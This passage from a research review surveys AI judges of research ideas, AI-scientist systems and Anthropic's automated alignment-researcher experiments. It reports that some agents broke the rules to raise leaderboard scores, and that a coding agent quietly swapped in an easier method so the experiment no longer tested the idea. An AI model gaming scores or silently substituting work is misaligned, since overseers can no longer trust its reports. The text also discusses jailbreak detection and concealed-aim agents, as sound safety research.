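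Predicting citations and agreeing with reviewers are separate skills. In Xin and colleagues' test, the existing model that best predicted citations had been trained on them, but it scored only 51.6% on peer review, little better than guessing. Reviewers and later readers evidently reward different things, so a model that has learned to imitate one group may have learned little about an idea's value.

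Xin and colleagues also found that existing judges could usually tell a clearly bad submission from an ordinary rejected one, but had trouble separating the better ideas from each other, which matters more to someone hoping to find one outstanding agenda. A single *r* doesn't show this weakness, because a judge can get a decent correlation just by spotting the failures.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether models can spot failures. Twelve models judged whether 1,099 real conference proposals had a sound experimental plan, with reviewers' soundness scores taken as the truth. On average the models approved 92% of the sound proposals, but also 74% of the unsound ones. If half of a group's candidates were unsound, this filter would raise the share of sound ones from 50% to only 55%. When told to be strict, the models approved only 20% of the unsound proposals,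 but also only 36% of the sound ones. The strict filter would raise the same group's share of sound candidates to 65%, but it would reject nearly two-thirds of the sound ones.

The reviewers had seen each paper's results and the models had not, so some of the disagreement may come from that difference rather than from model error. Twelve machine learning researchers therefore labelled 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers labelled unsound.

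Models have particular trouble telling whether an idea is neglected. Xin and colleagues gave four judging systems the ideas from 50 published papers, and the systems rated between 42% and 100% of the ideas as novel. One system rated every idea as novel even though it had found the original paper for 80% of them.

### Later papers as the measure of truth

Some researchers compare ideas with what a field went on to publish. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a model write 200 ideas on ten topics, including alignment and safety, and looked for similar papers from the following 30 months. An idea scored well if it resembled a paper with many citations or one at a leading conference. Among the ideas that drew on a literature search, another model's overall ratings had no clear relation to these scores, and its novelty ratings were negatively correlated with them (−0.29).

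Jiang concludes that models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. One proposal, for a game-theoretic framework for alignment between multiple AI systems, scored 8 out of 10 but matched nothing, and Jiang thinks it was too broad to be a publishable contribution. Jiang may be right, but also acknowledges that the measure favours conformity, so even a perfect judge of novelty would produce a negative correlation.

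Scoring forecasts by whether they match later papers can also reward vagueness. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, found that forecasts from an older model, Qwen2.5, matched later papers more often than those from its successor, Qwen3.5. The older model's forecasts were broader, which made them easier to match. *TastyBench* instead asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the TastyBench researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research taste.

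*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked whether ideas that match no later paper are overlooked opportunities or weak ideas. Six models read the literature up to 2025 in four areas of AI research and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The proposals matched the ideas in 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. Eleven reviewers then rated 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without being told which were which.

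| | Expected success, out of 100 | Overall rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 71 | 49 |
| Proposals that matched a 2026 paper | 54 | 39 |
| Proposals that matched none | 47 | 38 |

Zhong and colleagues infer that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. This is some evidence against expecting much from an idea just because nobody is working on it. But the reviewers were predicting success, which the experts in Wen and colleagues' study could not do, and in 86% of reviews they suspected that a machine had written the proposal. The overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals also hardly differ. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings, so resemblance to published work is not a reliable sign of quality either.

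### Predicting experiments from past results

Experimental results are the best measure of truth in this literature, and models have predicted them best when they could learn from earlier results. In Wen and colleagues' study, untrained models did no better than chance, while the trained model reached 77%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on leaderboard results match or beat much larger untrained ones.

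Published results are a filtered sample, however, because authors seldom publish a method that lost to its rivals. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested their model on unpublished projects from Si and colleagues' study, in which people carried out proposals. The model correctly predicted whether the new method would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases. This is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

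Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, avoided the filter by running the experiments themselves. They collected 2,653 results from nine research settings, using 171,862 hours of high-end processor time. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much changes such as a different mixture of training data would improve a system. Across five settings, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the measured gains. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the model also saw records of past experiments from the same setting.

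Having the records mattered more than which model was used. In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, and the worst model with records did slightly better (0.64) than the best model without them (0.62). In the setting of training a model to write code, just 34 past experiments raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. Records from other settings also helped, though less.

These correlations are much higher than any that have been shown for whole research proposals. They concern small changes to known systems, where the results are measured with a metric everyone accepts.

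### Agendas whose value stays unknown for years

Nobody has a set of past alignment agendas with agreed values from which a judge could learn. A judge can learn to predict a proxy, such as citations or the result of a first experiment, but then a second correlation comes in. If scores are related to value only through the proxy, then

*r* = (correlation of score with proxy) × (correlation of proxy with value)

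The scores from Xin and colleagues' judge correlated at about 0.65 with citations. If citations in alignment correlated at 0.3 with real progress, which is only a guess, the judge's scores would correlate at about 0.2 with progress. The best-scored of a thousand agendas would then be about 0.6 standard deviations better than average. Predicting citations better would help little, because even perfect predictions would raise the correlation with progress only to 0.3.

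With an *r* that low, a funder should avoid putting all its money into the top-ranked agenda. If there are 100 agendas and *r* is 0.2, the best one is among the ten highest-scored about 20% of the time, compared with 10% if ten were picked at random. At *r* = 0.6, it is among them about 60% of the time. Funding several agendas for a year and then reconsidering makes more sense than ranking them once, provided the year's results give some evidence of their value.

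Several judges are also better than one, especially if they think differently. The average score of ten judges, each with an *r* of 0.3 and independent errors, has a validity of about 0.7. If the judges read the same forums and share the same assumptions about future AI systems, their errors might correlate at 0.5, which would reduce the validity to about 0.4. An alignment funder would therefore benefit from including judges from rival schools of thought, collecting their scores before they talk to each other, and having them discuss only their largest disagreements.

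How many more ideas a group should generate depends on how many it already has. Going from 3 independent candidates to 30 multiplies the expected gain by 2.4 at any positive *r*, and a morphological box or a language model can supply the extra 27 with little effort. Going from 300 to 3,000 adds only about 23%. A group with several hundred candidates would probably do better to spend its time on small trials of the most promising ones, and to write down its predictions beforehand so that someone can later work out its *r*.

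## What AI-scientist systems have produced

A small trial of an idea costs much less when software can run it, and AI-scientist systems have run such trials since 2024. These systems could help people choose an alignment agenda by testing directions that people have picked or by picking directions themselves. There is much more evidence that they can carry out research than that they can choose which research to do.

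### Sakana's AI Scientist

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic collaborators built the best-known early system, The AI Scientist (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024). A language model proposes an idea and a plan for testing it, and rates how interesting, novel and feasible the idea is. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and drops the idea if it finds something too similar. A coding assistant edits an existing program to run the experiment, reads the results and plans the next experiment, repeating this up to five times. The model then writes a paper section by section, and an automated reviewer scores it by a machine learning conference's guidelines.

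People supplied the existing program, which fixed the topic, and one or two ideas as examples. In a run on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with 51 ideas and judged 49 of them novel. Eleven of those were dropped after failed experiments, and the other 38 became papers at a cost of roughly $7 each, or about $250 in total. The automated reviewer gave the papers an average score of 3.8, compared with about 6 for papers that a leading conference accepts.

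*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports an independent test of the system on reducing the energy use of recommendation software. The researchers gave it two example ideas that they knew were not new, one of which already appeared under the same name in papers on Semantic Scholar. The system labelled both as novel, along with all ten of its own ideas, one of which was a standard training technique. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers, but the automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven.

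The second version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), needed no starting program, searched the literature while forming its ideas, and tried many variants of each experiment, building on the best ones. The researchers entered three of its papers in a conference workshop on negative results. The system had produced about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme and about twenty more after the researchers asked for practical applications. People picked three of these roughly forty ideas, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each.

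One of the three papers scored well enough for acceptance, and Yamada and colleagues withdrew it, as arranged beforehand. Workshops typically accept 60 to 80% of submissions. The paper reported that a new penalty during training did not help a network generalise to new arithmetic problems. When the researchers checked the code, they found that about 57% of the test data might overlap with the training data. They compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit, which means that people made the main choices about which ideas deserved resources.

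According to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)*, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later account published in *Nature*, reports that the generated papers improve as the underlying model does. The coding errors of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what current models would produce, but the trouble with judging novelty has lasted longer.

### Recognising a new idea

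Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested the novelty checks from several systems, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge wherever a check needed one. They disguised 95 published papers as 380 new proposals and gave each check a short list of papers that included the original. They then removed the original and ran the checks again. Finally, they ran the checks on 400 machine-written ideas that were not in the earlier papers on the list but at least partly matched later papers.

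| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected, of 380 | Rejected with the original removed, of 380 | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| Filter from Si and colleagues' 2024 comparison | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| CoI-Agent, another idea generator | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

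Beel and colleagues found that the first AI Scientist accepted every idea, but in Liu and colleagues' test its check rejected half of the new ideas. The difference probably comes from the model and the search. Beel and colleagues used an older model, whose keyword searches missed relevant papers. Liu and colleagues gave a newer model the most similar papers directly, and it often classified similar ideas as duplicates.

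Suppose a group has 100 candidate ideas, half of them already published. On these figures, the AI Scientist's check would remove all 50 published ideas but keep only 24 of the new ones. ClaimNov, which compares a proposal's separate claims with earlier work, would let about two published ideas through and keep 49 new ones. ClaimNov is much better for finding neglected directions, because a person can spot the few remaining duplicates later but would never see the 26 new ideas that the AI Scientist's check removed.

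However, researchers soon published the new ideas in the test, so it does not show how the checks treat ideas that nobody is pursuing. Such ideas may have fewer closely related papers and so pass the checks more easily.

### Co-Scientist and its laboratory tests

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. Google DeepMind (2026) announced it in May, when *Nature* published the paper by Gottweis, Costa and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind launches Co-Scientist multi-agent AI system for research* describes six agents. Some propose hypotheses and map how they relate, others criticise and rank them through simulated scientific debates, and the rest rework the highest-ranked ones. The ranking is still a judgment made before anyone has tested the hypotheses, but in biology a laboratory can then check the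 winner.

Scientists set Co-Scientist's research goals. In one case, the goal was to find existing drugs that could be repurposed to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Co-Scientist wrote proposals in the style of grant applications, and expert oncologists chose which to test, according to Google Cloud's *Accelerating Scientific Breakthroughs with AI* (2026). Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* reports that some of the drugs selectively killed leukaemia cells at realistic concentrations. In another case, Co-Scientist suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis, and tests on miniature liver tissue supported them.

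Few of the idea generators described earlier have had experimental successes like these. But the laboratory tested only the leukaemia proposals that the oncologists had selected, so the results don't show how much of the success came from the system's judgment and how much from theirs. Also testing a few randomly chosen low-ranked proposals would show how much the ranking contributed.

The third case concerned how bacteria pass on genes involved in antibiotic resistance. Co-Scientist proposed a mechanism that collaborators at Imperial College had already discovered but not yet published. This is a good test of whether a system can reach a correct answer without finding it in a paper, but it can't show that the system picks good questions, because the people who set the question knew it had an interesting answer.

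Google has since connected Co-Scientist to laboratory equipment. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) used it with a partly automated reactor to design a safer way of making MXenes, a known family of very thin materials. The experiment produced a layered material with important structural similarities to MXenes. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the Google team and the developers of Robin, a similar system, both stress that a scientist would always be in the loop.

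### Learning from results

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built software that turns written ideas into code, runs many experiments at once and returns the scores to the model that proposed the ideas. They chose two problems with established baselines and clear metrics: training a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and improving a small model's accuracy at mathematics through further training.

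In each round after the first, the proposing model wrote some variations on ideas that had beaten the baseline and some deliberately different ideas. Each model produced 500 ideas for the mathematics problem and 800 for the speed problem.

| Problem | Baseline | Best machine result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

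The human results came from students on a Stanford course and from a public speed contest. The winning idea on mathematics was a simpler version of the standard algorithm with carefully tuned settings. Feedback helped on the speed problem, where three rounds of search with GPT-5 beat the best of the same number of ideas written without feedback.

Si and colleagues did not assess novelty, but they noticed that several of the models' ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, even though the models could not search the literature. They take this as a sign that such systems could support frontier research. The resemblance is less encouraging for anyone looking for neglected ideas, because other researchers had already reached these.

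The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas that scored well. The reward for each idea was its measured performance, or zero if its code failed to run. The average score rose, but the best score in each batch did not. For the speed problem, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start of training and 119 by the end. Ideas the model reasoned about for longer had failed to run more often, so the model probably learned from the rewards to prefer ideas that were easy to implement.

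An alignment funder who rewarded quick, measurable results could have the same effect on people, and would probably draw them away from agent foundations.

### Four attempts and one finished paper

Trehan and Chopra (2026) documented their failures in unusual detail in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They chose three areas of AI research, including safety, and started from more than 135 papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined pairs of papers into new ideas, and other prompts helped shortlist them. For the first three projects, Trehan and Chopra also asked some of the original papers' authors for advice. Four ideas reached the experimental stage, where three failed.

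The authors' replies contained information that a novelty check would probably miss. For example, Gemini proposed a change to world models, which learn to predict what will happen in an environment. It suggested training them to match an image-recognition model's representation of a scene instead of the scene's exact pixels. An author replied that this was one of the first things they had tried, and that it could lose details needed for control. Trehan and Chopra went ahead, but the coding agent's version of the standard method performed 95% below published benchmarks, so they had no useful baseline for the new method.

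Another project was supposed to test planning by searching a tree of possible futures. When training ran too slowly, the coding agent replaced the tree search with a conventional method, so the experiment no longer tested the idea. These failures are only weak evidence that the ideas were bad, and anyone who uses such a system to screen research directions has to check what it actually ran.

For the fourth project, Trehan and Chopra put feasibility ahead of novelty. The project tested a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The detector sends a model the same prompt several times and flags the prompt if the answers differ in meaning, on the theory that a jailbreak sets the model's safety training against its training to follow instructions. It missed 85 to 98% of jailbreaks, mainly because well-trained models refused in nearly the same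 words each time, so the detector classified the prompts as safe.

A revision agent then changed the project into a study of why the detector failed. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper as one of 48 from 254 valid submissions. The human reviewer pointed out that the method came from earlier work on detecting false statements, and that the paper was original mostly in showing the method's limits. Turning a failed method into a useful negative result was a sensible choice of direction, but a much smaller choice than deciding to work on jailbreaks.

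### Mathematics and an enzyme

Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, surveyed developments up to June 2026 and concluded that end-to-end systems did not yet consistently meet the standards of major conferences. By autumn, AI was producing much stronger results on problems that people had already posed. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*

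*New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model made progress on about 9% of them. The results were new, but people had already judged the questions worth asking.

OpenAI also did not have to predict which problems the model could solve, because it could try them all. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). When attempts are cheap and success is this easy to recognise, poor judgment about where to start does little harm. An alignment agenda has no equivalent of a proof checker, so after running 4,000 of them, people would still have to interpret each set of results.

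In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. The system's function was still unknown in early October. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN (October 2026) reported the dispute in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

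Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, September 2026). It is therefore disputed how much of the search's direction the agents chose.

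According to Mestre, a capable team had already made the finding but not published it, so it was not neglected. If so, the agents' work saved at most the time until that team published. In a fast-growing field, much of the work can be unpublished. If a field's output doubles every year and a project takes a year to publish, the field has as many projects under way at any moment as it has ever published. Alignment may be close to this, since the share of safety papers in Silva's count of conference papers rose about thirteenfold in five years. Writing to a few people who work on related problems, as Trehan and Chopra did, may reveal more than another database search.

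### When trying an idea is cheaper than judging it

People set the subject or goal in nearly all of these cases and often chose among the ideas too. Hardly anyone has let an AI system choose a research direction and then followed it to an outcome, so these cases don't show that AI systems would choose badly. Experiments with agents on alignment problems come closer to such a test.

Cheap experiments make it possible to try every candidate on a long list. The box about supervising AI systems has 351 combinations left. Kong and colleagues put the cost of the first AI Scientist at roughly $15 a paper, so a paper on every combination would cost about $5,300. Another system in their survey wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, and at that speed all 351 would take about a month. Somebody would then have to read them, which at an hour each is nearly nine weeks of full-time work, so an unselective search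 postpones the work of judging ideas but doesn't remove it.

The first results would also favour some combinations only because they are easier to test. A system could quickly test whether a trusted model catches honest errors in a chat assistant's written reasoning. It would have to build a convincing disloyal agent before it could test whether agents notice a teammate's concealed aims, and it might fail or substitute something easier without reporting it. A group using such trials should therefore decide in advance what would count as a fair test of each direction, and treat a failed run as missing evidence instead of scoring it as zero.

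## Experiments with AI agents that choose alignment research directions

In 2026, Anthropic ran two experiments in which AI agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), decided how to approach an alignment problem, tested their ideas and built on the results. The directions they chose were families of training methods, such as filtering the training data or having a model learn from its own answers. These are much narrower than research agendas, but both experiments measured the outcomes of the chosen directions and varied how the agents got their starting points, which hardly any study of idea generation has done.

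### A weak teacher and a strong student

Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of scalable oversight in which a weak AI model stands in for people. The weak model labels some training examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels, including the wrong ones. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as if all the labels had been correct.

Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

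PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. For example, if the teacher scored 60%, the student reached 75% and the ceiling was 80%, the PGR would be 0.75.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on this problem in parallel. The models they trained had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Each agent had its own workspace, plus access to a shared forum for findings and a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

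The comparison favoured the agents in several ways. The two researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the code for the human baselines. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so their score of 0.97 came from a test they had been optimising against.

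Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new datasets, where the models had to check mathematical answers and computer code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse. Most of the human baselines scored around 0.2 on these datasets, so the best method was an improvement, but some of its original success depended on the data it was developed on.

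The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it was one that had scored 0.78. The method uses the strong model's initial preferences to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right and to correct the doubtful ones. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers tried only one simple way of eliciting them, so the result doesn't show that the method can't work on a large model, and it is even weaker evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

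### Loose directions and finished ideas

Wen and colleagues also compared two ways of starting a team. In one team of nine, each agent got a different and deliberately vague direction, such as to use interpretability tools or to think about reweighting the training data. The other team got no directions. It reached a PGR of somewhat less than 0.7, almost three times the human baseline. The directed team's PGR rose faster and finished higher.

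To see how widely each team searched, the researchers had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families and tracked the entropy, a measure of how evenly the ideas were spread over the families. The undirected agents' ideas quickly became concentrated in a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, while the directed agents' ideas stayed spread out.

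This is the best evidence so far that laying out the options first can improve results as well as variety. The list of starting points works like one column of a morphological box, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that a similar list made models' ideas more varied. However, Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, so the difference between the teams could partly be luck. Agents in a team read one another's findings, and a lucky discovery by one agent can improve the results of all nine.

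During development, the researchers tried giving the agents more detailed guidance, in the form of a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The agents made much less progress with it. The pool leaned heavily towards a few directions, again including self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the imbalance without removing it. Many ideas also sounded principled but didn't work, and agents that had committed to them kept working on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have used the computing time on something else.

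Wen and colleagues give no figures for this comparison and say they did not validate it at full scale. If the result holds up, it is a reason to be careful about how structured methods are used. Writing up every combination in a morphological box as a proposal produces a pool of specific ideas. The box could instead give each researcher one option to explore, with the details left until after the first experiments. This approach makes most sense where experiments need few resources.

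Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow of planning, writing code and running a full experiment. They rushed into large experiments before checking the assumption behind an idea. Agents without a set order tended to test the assumption first with a small experiment.

The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which scored 0.75, trained the strong model only on the half of the examples where the teacher's label best fit the strong model's internal representation of the data. The researchers call this idea "alien". They did not publish a list of their predictions, so nobody can calculate how accurate they were overall, but the surprises are another sign that experts find it hard to tell which methods will work.

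Anthropic suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the intuition for which ideas are promising. This is plausible where trials need few resources and are easy to score, as with OpenAI's 4,000 mathematics problems, but a funder can't try out five-year agendas this way.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, power seeking, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each behaviour, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train it out of a small open-weight model.

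Before each run, four other agents surveyed the research literature. Each member of the team then chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result went on a shared leaderboard with the code. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

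share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

They combined the *n* shares using the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of their product. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would get 34%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. A method that closed none of the gap on just one benchmark would get zero. This stops an agent from winning by fixing only the easiest part of a problem.

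Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but the check could detect only large losses. With the winning methods, the models scored lower on following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, though each drop was within the margin of error.

Anthropic reports that the winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and mostly persisted in tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI system holds adversarial conversations with another to draw out bad behaviour. In both the April and August experiments, some agents broke the rules to raise their scores, and the researchers excluded the attempts they detected.

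The August researchers had more success with a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent worked directly on the large model instead of transferring a method from a small one, which may be why it did better than the April transfer. But it optimised against the same Petri audit that supplied the final score, so the comparison with the released model probably overstates the agent's performance.

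### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could use AI assistants to find papers and help with writing, but the concept had to be their own. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

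The people never saw results and could not revise their ideas, so an idea that failed on one benchmark scored zero, whereas an agent whose method had the same flaw could read the scores and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the people.

The agents also made far more attempts. Their figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, while people supplied about four ideas per failure. If all the scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average.

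Part of that advantage is real, because trying more methods does find better ones, but part is luck in the scoring. Chen and colleagues used Petri audits to test methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two failures. On deception, the winning method was no safer in the audit conversations than one from the middle of the leaderboard. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the top of the leaderboard showed only a small further gain over the middle.

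For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one. This implies that the best human idea closed roughly 60 to 70% of the gap, depending on whether "20% better" means a ratio or percentage points.

That human idea was also similar to the agents' winning method. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, using its own honest answers as the target. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement planted in the prompt was true, which taught the model to correct false statements without also contradicting true ones. So for deception, the agents won by starting from much the same idea and having the chance to refine it, not by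 finding a direction that people had missed.

Chen and colleagues take the result as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest between agents and people. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. This is attractive because an agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150. The experiment is some evidence against spending months devising a better method for a failure that already has good benchmarks.

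### Human starting points, variety and novelty

Chen and colleagues then launched 30 runs that each began with one of the human proposals, and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The guided agents first had to implement the proposal faithfully, but could later change or abandon it. The two groups performed about equally well.

Every run began with a survey of mostly human-written research, so the experiment tested the value of adding one more human idea to a large collection. The result is fairly clear on that narrower question, but it does not show that agents can do without human ideas.

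Another jailbreak experiment tested the effect of varying the ideas given to agents within a team. Seven teams got no human idea, seven got one idea shared by all five agents, and seven got five different ideas, one per agent. The teams with five ideas searched more widely at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for those sharing one idea. This is equivalent to working evenly on about 3.7 families of methods instead of 2.8. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run all the teams were at about 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 families. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

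The agents converged on similar methods in the main runs too. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a published technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. But on jailbreaks and on models' tendency to conceal uncertainty, the agents changed their main type of training partway through when another performed better.

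Across the ten runs, variety stayed roughly level or fell slightly while scores rose. Chen and colleagues report no correlation between how broadly agents explored and how well they did. Teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, and the paper describes this early, exploratory phase as the productive one. But in most searches the easy gains come first, so scores would follow that pattern even if variety contributed nothing.

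The research direction mattered a great deal. In one test on sycophancy, the agents' best method closed 4.5% of the gap when they were limited to ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and 26.4% when they could use any kind of training. Also allowing a technique that keeps the trained model's predictions close to those of a reference version raised the 4.5% to 18.7%. These were single runs, but the differences are large. Human suggestions may have added little because the agents could already find the better kinds of training in the literature.

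The researchers also tried forcing the agents to be original. In two extra runs, a language model scored each proposal from 1 to 100 on how surprising it would be to someone who knew the literature, and the agents could test only proposals scoring above 60.

| | Novelty of the winning method, without and with the filter | Benchmark score with the filter | Safety in Petri conversations with the filter |
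|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39, 64 | Better | Worse |
| Power seeking | 42, 66 | About the same | Much better |

On sycophancy, the more original method scored higher on the benchmarks but was only slightly safer than the untrained model in conversation. Someone looking only at the benchmarks would conclude that novelty helped with sycophancy and would miss most of its benefit on power seeking. The experiment included only one filtered run per failure, so it can't establish whether novelty itself caused either result. The filtered runs do show that agents can move away from familiar methods when forced to, without necessarily lowering their score.

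### Why variety helped in one study and not in the other

Giving agents different directions seemed to help in April but made no difference in August. Neither team tested why the results differed, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that the August teams never stayed varied for long. The April directions kept agents working on different ideas throughout the run, but the human ideas in August did so for only about 20 methods. If variety helps only when it lasts, the August experiment barely tested it. The form of the guidance may explain why the variety faded. The April agents got vague areas to explore, where they could keep coming up with new ideas, while the August agents got finished proposals, which they could implement, compare with the leaderboard and drop.

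The problems also differed. If one of eleven families of methods is much better than the rest and nobody knows which, a team spread over nine families has an 82% chance of including it, compared with 18% for a team crowded into two. But if the literature already identifies the best family, both teams will start there, and spreading out wastes effort. The April problem may have been closer to the first case, since existing methods did badly on it. The ten failures in August may have been closer to the second, since all were widely studied and every agent had a survey of what had worked.

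Better models may also need less help. Opus 4.8 might recognise and abandon a dead end that Opus 4.6 would have kept pursuing. Alternatively, the April result could be due more to chance than it appears, because it comes from only one team of each kind.

Running several directed and several undirected teams on both problems, with and without the survey, would distinguish between some of these explanations. If each team cost as much as the successful one in April, ten teams of each kind would cost about $360,000 on the weak-to-strong problem alone. That is expensive for an experiment about research methods, but much cheaper than answering the same question with human research groups.

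The April problem seems the better analogy for choosing alignment agendas, because the field has no agreed best approach and no survey could tell a newcomer which agenda will work. If the conjecture about vague areas is right, a funder who wants variety should assign people to different areas and protect those assignments for a while. A collection of finished proposals with a shared ranking might lead everyone to choose the same agenda.

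### Errors in research that is hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute argue that using AI agents to automate alignment research could produce convincing but badly mistaken conclusions about safety, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish crisp tasks, where people can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. They are concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, and they think alignment research is full of these.

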